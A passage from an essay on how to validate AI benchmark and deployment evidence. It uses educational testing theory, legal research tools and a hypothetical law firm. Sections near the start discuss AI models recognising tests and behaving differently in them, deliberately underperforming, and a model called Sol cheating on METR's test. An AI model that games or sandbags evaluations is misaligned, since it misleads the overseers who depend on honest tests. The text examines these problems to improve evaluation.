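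According to OpenAI, AI models don't seem able to tell simulated conversations from real ones. OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks. If a team replays 100,000 conversations and finds no case of a given misbehaviour, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have 3,000 cases a day. Targeted tests can create the rare situation, but they can't show how often it will occur.

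### Testing what an AI model can do and what it is inclined to do

Hong's trial was about what AI models can help people do, while the OpenAI forecasts were about what AI models tend to do without being asked. Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Sleeper Agents*, argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that the first kind of question is easier to test reliably. He calls a test of whether an AI model could do something if it tried a *capability evaluation*, and a test of when it would try an *alignment evaluation*.

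Hubinger compares four kinds of test by what the tester has to assume. He argues that testers can train an AI model on a task before testing whether it can do it, which should normally correct any deliberate underperformance. This doesn't work for testing inclination, because training a model to do something changes how inclined it is to do it.

| Kind of test | What it is mainly good for | What the tester has to assume |
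|---|---|---|
| Testing without further training | Capability or inclination | The AI model isn't gaming the test |
| Training by rewarding success, then testing | Capability | Successful attempts occur during training, so that there is something to reward |
| Training on examples of the same kind as the test, then testing | Capability | The AI model can't interfere with its own training |
| Examining how well people understand the AI model's internal workings | Possibly inclination | Not yet known |

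Hubinger thinks the third row's assumption will hold until AI models far exceed human ability, because interfering with training would take detailed knowledge of how training changes the model. He expects the first row's assumption to fail much sooner. An AI model that treats every situation as a possible test would be very hard to fool, however realistic the prompts.

OpenAI's statement that evaluation awareness has already affected behavioural tests supports Hubinger's worry about the first row. The success of Williams's forecasts seems to count against it, since they also relied on tests of inclination without any further training. But Hubinger's claim is conditional, and the forecasts worked for AI models that apparently couldn't recognise the simulation. This is a good reason to trust such tests today on common kinds of misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about a future AI model that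 is better at recognising tests and has a reason to behave differently in them.

His confidence in capability tests also applies to fewer tests than it may seem to. Most benchmarks belong in the first row, because testers ask the questions without first training the AI model on that kind of task. Sol's cheating on METR's time-horizon test shows that results on such tests can depend on a model's inclination as well as its capability.

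Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, add assumptions that are unrelated to gaming. Companies often argue that an AI model is safe because it failed a test task that stands in for a dangerous one. This argument works only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the test task. The testers must also have got the model's best performance, which is hard to establish when a score depends on the harness as much as Sol's did on ARC-AGI-3. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but they see no way at present to justify them for AI systems that act on their own, which might find a route to the same result that no tester had considered.

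The trials add a further difficulty, because a company may correctly establish that an AI model knows how to do something without knowing whether a beginner using that model will succeed. Training the model on the task before testing it would not have shown Hong's team how many beginners would notice a wrong answer.

Hubinger is right that training can help show whether an AI model is deliberately underperforming on a test of capability, but not whether it is holding back on a test of inclination. In both kinds of test, though, seeing a behaviour is better evidence than failing to see it. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating can solve it, at least under those conditions, and one that deceives a user in a realistic test is capable of doing so in use. A failure to solve the problem is more convincing if the model still fails after training on similar problems. Testers who see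 no deception can make the next test more realistic or run it for longer.

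## Checking that the separate inferences form one argument

Suppose a developer has good evidence that its AI model answers legal questions well, and a law firm has good evidence that its lawyers catch most errors in drafts written by AI. Even if both results are right, together they don't show that the firm's finished work will be sound, because the developer and the firm may have studied different tasks and counted different errors.

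### Writing out the use of a score as an argument

Educational testers have an established way of laying out such reasoning. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that testers had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kind a particular test needed. In his view, they were making quick progress without knowing whether they were heading in the right direction.

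In Kane's remedy, the tester first writes an *interpretive argument*, listing the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to a statement about someone, and perhaps to a decision. She then builds a *validity argument*, weighing the evidence for each assumption. The most doubtful assumptions need evidence most, so she can't just collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

*Validation of educational assessments* describes four inferences in Kane's later framework, any of which may fail. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies them to a checklist for people learning to set up a surgical robot.

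| Inference | What it assumes | Evidence for the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score records the performance accurately | Yes-or-no items with written definitions, scored online at the time |
| Generalisation | Another rater or occasion would give a similar score | Agreement between independent, blinded raters |
| Extrapolation | Performance in the test reflects real practice | A working robot, items drawn from expert practice, and a modest relation to scores on basic robotic skills |
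| Decision | Acting on the score is justified | Enough for giving learners feedback, but not yet for accreditation |

More raters would strengthen the second row but not the last. Kane (2013) argues more generally in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't make up for weakness in another.

Some testing specialists would take the decision out of the list. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and for using it. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the profession's official standards, which treats interpretation and use as one idea. Cizek is right that the two need different evidence, as the checklist shows. But a hospital deciding whether to accredit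 someone needs both kinds of evidence, so it makes sense to record them together while judging each separately.

### When two sound inferences do not combine

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Kane's approach to AI. His paper is a preprint by a single author. It states a *non-composition principle*:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

An argument may draw one inference and then use its conclusion in a second. Even if the evidence for each inference is strong enough for its stated use, the evidence for the combined inference may not be.

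To check a join, Reynolds describes the point where one inference ends and the point where the next begins, using the same five entries for each:

- the *object*, such as an AI model alone or a product that also searches a database
- the *population*, meaning the rule that decides which cases count
- the *conditions*, such as prompts, tools and instructions to reviewers
- the *outcome*, such as a correct answer or an error left in a finished document
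- the *period*, including the version of the system

If an entry differs, the argument needs evidence that bridges the difference. A shared phrase such as "legal tasks" can hide a mismatch in all five entries.

In one of his invented examples, an AI model correctly answers 90 per cent of the legal questions in a benchmark when given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the fabricated citations in draft memos from a product that looks up cases for itself. Multiplying the two figures gives a reassuring 89 per cent, but this isn't the success rate of anything. Suppose the product overlooks a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, in a fifth of its drafts. The benchmark doesn't test searching, and the lawyers are checking for fabricated citations, so the omissions go unnoticed. A fifth of the finished memos would then be defective, even though both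 original figures are correct.

Comparing the five entries would expose that gap. A harder case arises when all five match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the reviewed memo still has one. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states d of the draft. A study of review usually gives P(Z | D), which ignores the score. Using it in the formula is safe if reviewers are equally good at catching defects from high-scoring and low-scoring systems. They may not be, since a better system may make fewer but subtler mistakes. Here are some invented figures for 100 requests given to each of two systems:

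| | Lower-scoring system | Higher-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 40 | 10 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 39 | 6 |
| Defects left, if reviewers catch 90 per cent | 4 | 1 |
| Defects actually left | 1 | 4 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90 per cent. Applying that average to each system predicts the wrong number of defects for both and ranks the systems in the wrong order. Reynolds concedes that comparing the entries would have revealed the problem if the studies had recorded the type of defect. When studies do record the type, the analyst should add it as an entry and compare again.

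Kane already asks for an interpretive argument to be coherent and complete, so an obvious objection is that he covers all this. Reynolds agrees that Kane's framework has room for assumptions about joins and doesn't claim to have found a gap in it. He replies that Kane's warning about weak links presupposes a chain, whereas AI developers, customers and outside researchers usually produce their evidence separately, and someone assembles it later. The first step is then to check whether the evidence forms a chain at all. I think this is a fair defence of a useful checklist, but it is not yet evidence that the checklist works. Reynolds himself proposes studying whether evaluators catch more failures when they use it.

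### Composition, convergence and replacement

Benchmark evidence and workplace evidence can be related in several ways, and the phrase "benchmark plus local validation" could describe any of them.

In *composition*, the conclusion of one study is a premise of the next. To show this for the law firm, researchers would have to run several systems on the same requests and check whether those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defects.

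In *convergence*, separate studies support the same claim without either depending on the other. Reynolds cites work by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. Scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires were correlated, as theory predicts, and this is some evidence about what the questionnaires measure. But for both traits, the questionnaires ranked the language models in the opposite order to their behaviour in matched tasks. Agreement between the questionnaires was therefore no substitute for evidence about behaviour.

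In *replacement*, direct evidence from where the product is used makes the earlier inference unnecessary. If the firm checks a sample of its own finished memos, it can decide whether to use the product without knowing whether the underlying AI model is good at legal reasoning in general. A good result from that check doesn't confirm the benchmark, but companies can easily present it as confirmation when both studies come out well.

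### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Sellers of legal research software have made a leap much like the ones Reynolds describes. Their products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies inferred the quality of the answers from the quality of the database, and published no measurements to support the inference.

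In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 preregistered questions to three tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

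| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The figures are rounded. According to Reynolds, the published rate was above 17 per cent for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools. In the last column, Ask Practical Law AI did no worse than Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often gave incomplete answers. If we exclude those, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in nearly half of its remaining answers and Lexis+ AI in about a fifth.

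Part of the trouble was that "hallucination-free" can describe more than one outcome. LexisNexis's claim is defensible if the term means only that the linked case exists. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer who reads the advertisement as a promise of correct answers is relying on an outcome the company did not have in mind.

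The percentages depend on the researchers' mix of questions, 22 of which contained a deliberate false premise, so a firm with a different mix should expect a different rate. LexisNexis also released a new version after the tests, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the products lawyers can buy in late 2026 perform. They still show that a sound database does not guarantee sound answers.

### A hypothetical law firm

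Reynolds works through a full example with an imaginary employment-law group in Ontario and hypothetical results. A developer reports that an AI model scores highly on questions when the legal materials are supplied. The firm is considering a product built on that model. The product searches a legal database and drafts a one-page memo for a lawyer to check line by line. The firm wants to use it for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get.

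The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind, none of which it used to set up the product. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. The product then drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases placed near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two versions, and scorers count the memos with a defect before and after review. A defect is a citation whose source can't be found, a passage that doesn't support its claim, or a missing required authority.

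The firm also fixes its rule in advance. It calls a use *supported* if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of reviewed memos are defective and no dead citation remains. The use is *defeated* if the firm can be equally confident that the rate is above 3 per cent, or if a dead citation remains after review, and it is *unresolved* in all other cases.

| Request and search results | Defects in drafts | Defects after review | 95 per cent bound | Dead citations left | Status |
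|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | below 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | below 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | above 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | above 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

With normal search results, review removes 37 of the 38 defects in memos on termination clauses. If the firm had studied only those memos and assumed that review works equally well for notice periods, it would have expected one or two defects to survive there. In this hypothetical example, 18 do. Averaging the two kinds of request would also mislead the firm. It would find 19 surviving defects in 400 memos, or 4.75 per cent, and reject both uses, even though the one for termination clauses works.

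None of this tests the developer's benchmark. The firm tried one product, whose score is the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos are defective. The local study replaces the inference from the benchmark, and it covers only this version of the product and this way of reviewing. The firm still has to compare supervised drafting with the alternatives, such as using the product only to suggest searches, and weigh the lawyers' time and the harm a surviving error could do.

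### Averages that hide what the next step needs

A chain can also break because a report leaves out something that the next user needs. Suppose testers score the same N items before and after a change, such as adding irrelevant text to each question. If δᵢ is the change in the score of item i, two ways to summarise the changes are

L = (1/N) Σ δᵢ

INS = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|

L is the net change, in which gains and losses cancel. INS, short for item instability, is the average size of the changes whatever their direction. Reynolds constructs three sets of 100 items for which L is zero:

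| State | L | INS | Average fall among the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no item changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 50 items rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C: no item changes, but ten have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader who sees only L can't tell the three apart. Adding INS identifies B, but C still looks like A, because a serious failure that never changes doesn't show up in any measure of change. To find it, someone has to report the losses themselves. Reynolds confirmed this with simulated data for which he knew the true values. Both of his estimates were close, but only the estimated loss revealed the failure. The estimated fall among the worst tenth was 0.001, against a true value of zero, and the estimated loss for the riskiest tenth was 0.79, against a true value of 0.80.

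State B has a real counterpart. Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons, each of one AI model on one benchmark. The median absolute net change was 0.0068, while the median item instability was about ten times as large, at 0.0678. The comparisons are not independent, because they share questions and involve related AI models.

The law firm needs to know which kinds of questions the model gets wrong. Suppose an AI model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and all ten mistakes are among the 20 questions that require recent case law. If every request at the firm requires recent case law, the relevant accuracy is 50 per cent. The firm could work this out from item-by-item results but not from the total. Developers may have good reasons not to publish every item, and Reynolds accepts alternatives such as giving an independent auditor access.

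### How uncertainty accumulates

Even when the steps do join, the conclusion is usually less certain than any of them. If four steps each have a 90 per cent chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66 per cent. If nobody knows how the steps depend on one another, the chance could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. Each step fails 10 per cent of the time. If no two ever fail together, at least one fails 40 per cent of the time, which leaves 60. If they all fail together, the chain fails only 10 per cent of the time, which leaves 90. With ten such steps the independent figure is 35 per cent and the possible range is from 0 to 90.

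Steps often depend on one another in AI testing. Two studies may use the same questions, the same automatic scorer or closely related AI models, so that one flaw affects both. This dependence can make a chain more likely to hold than it would be if the steps were independent. But two studies that agree may also provide little more evidence than one, and analysts who count them separately will give each step too high a probability.

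The weakest step matters most. If one of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance of being right and the others 90 per cent, the chance that all four are right, assuming independence, is 36 per cent. Raising the three stronger steps to 99 per cent, probably at great expense, increases this only to 49 per cent, while raising the weak one to 90 per cent increases it to 66. This is why Kane advises starting with the most doubtful assumption.

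The conclusion also has to include the uncertainty in the measured quantities. If between 10 and 20 per cent of drafts have a defect, and reviewers miss between 5 and 15 per cent of those, then between 0.5 and 3 per cent of memos are still defective after review. An analyst who multiplied the midpoints would report 1.5 per cent and might not notice that the upper end of the range reaches the firm's limit.

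In practice the probabilities for whole steps are mostly guesses, so I would multiply them to decide where to look for more evidence, not to calculate a final figure. Multiplying them also can't reveal a missing step, as in Reynolds's example of the overlooked cases, where nobody had estimated the probability that mattered.

### An audit form

Reynolds wants evaluators to fill in a record before they see the final results. They write down one claim that the results could contradict, describe both the system measured and the system the claim is about, and list the differences between them most likely to make the claim fail. For each difference, they name the evidence that would show whether it does and who could supply that evidence. They then set the rule for success and failure, check that each inference connects to the next, and keep the decision separate from the findings. A small firm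 can do a lighter version with a few past files and a log of errors if it makes a narrower claim.

Barnett and Thiergart proposed something similar for regulation. Developers who argue from tests that an AI system is safe would have to publish their assumptions for outside experts to review, and stop development if they couldn't justify those assumptions. Outside checking currently seems rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot in which none of ten AI alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim, though the sample was small and only one person graded the papers.

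A completed form can still be worthless, because someone can fill every line with weak evidence or keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes. The form below uses Reynolds's hypothetical firm as an example. The claim is that, because the AI model scored highly on the benchmark, fewer than 3 per cent of the firm's reviewed memos on termination clauses will be defective over the next six months.

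| Entry | From the benchmark to the firm | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | From one version of an AI model to a product with a database, prompts and a lawyer's review | Only the developer can identify the version; only the deployer can describe the review |
| Population | From questions written to the benchmark's rules to requests that meet the firm's written rule | Only the developer for the questions; only the deployer for the requests |
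| Conditions | From supplied texts to a live search | Only the developer for the test settings; only the deployer for the firm's database and instructions |
| Outcome | From a correct answer to a defect left after review | Only the developer for item-by-item results; only the deployer for defects in finished memos |
| Period | From the test date to the next six months | Only the developer can give notice of changes to the AI model; only the deployer can record changes in its own procedures |
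| Shared evidence | Whether the AI model saw the benchmark's questions in training | Only the developer |
| Effect of review | Whether lawyers miss more of the errors that high-scoring systems make | Neither alone; someone must compare several systems on the firm's requests |
| Local result (hypothetical) | 1 defect in 200 memos, with an upper bound of 2.35 per cent | Only the deployer |
| Relation between the studies | Replacement | Anyone who has both records |
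| Status | Unresolved as worded; supported for this version if the firm drops "because the AI model scored highly" and the six-month forecast | Anyone who has both records |
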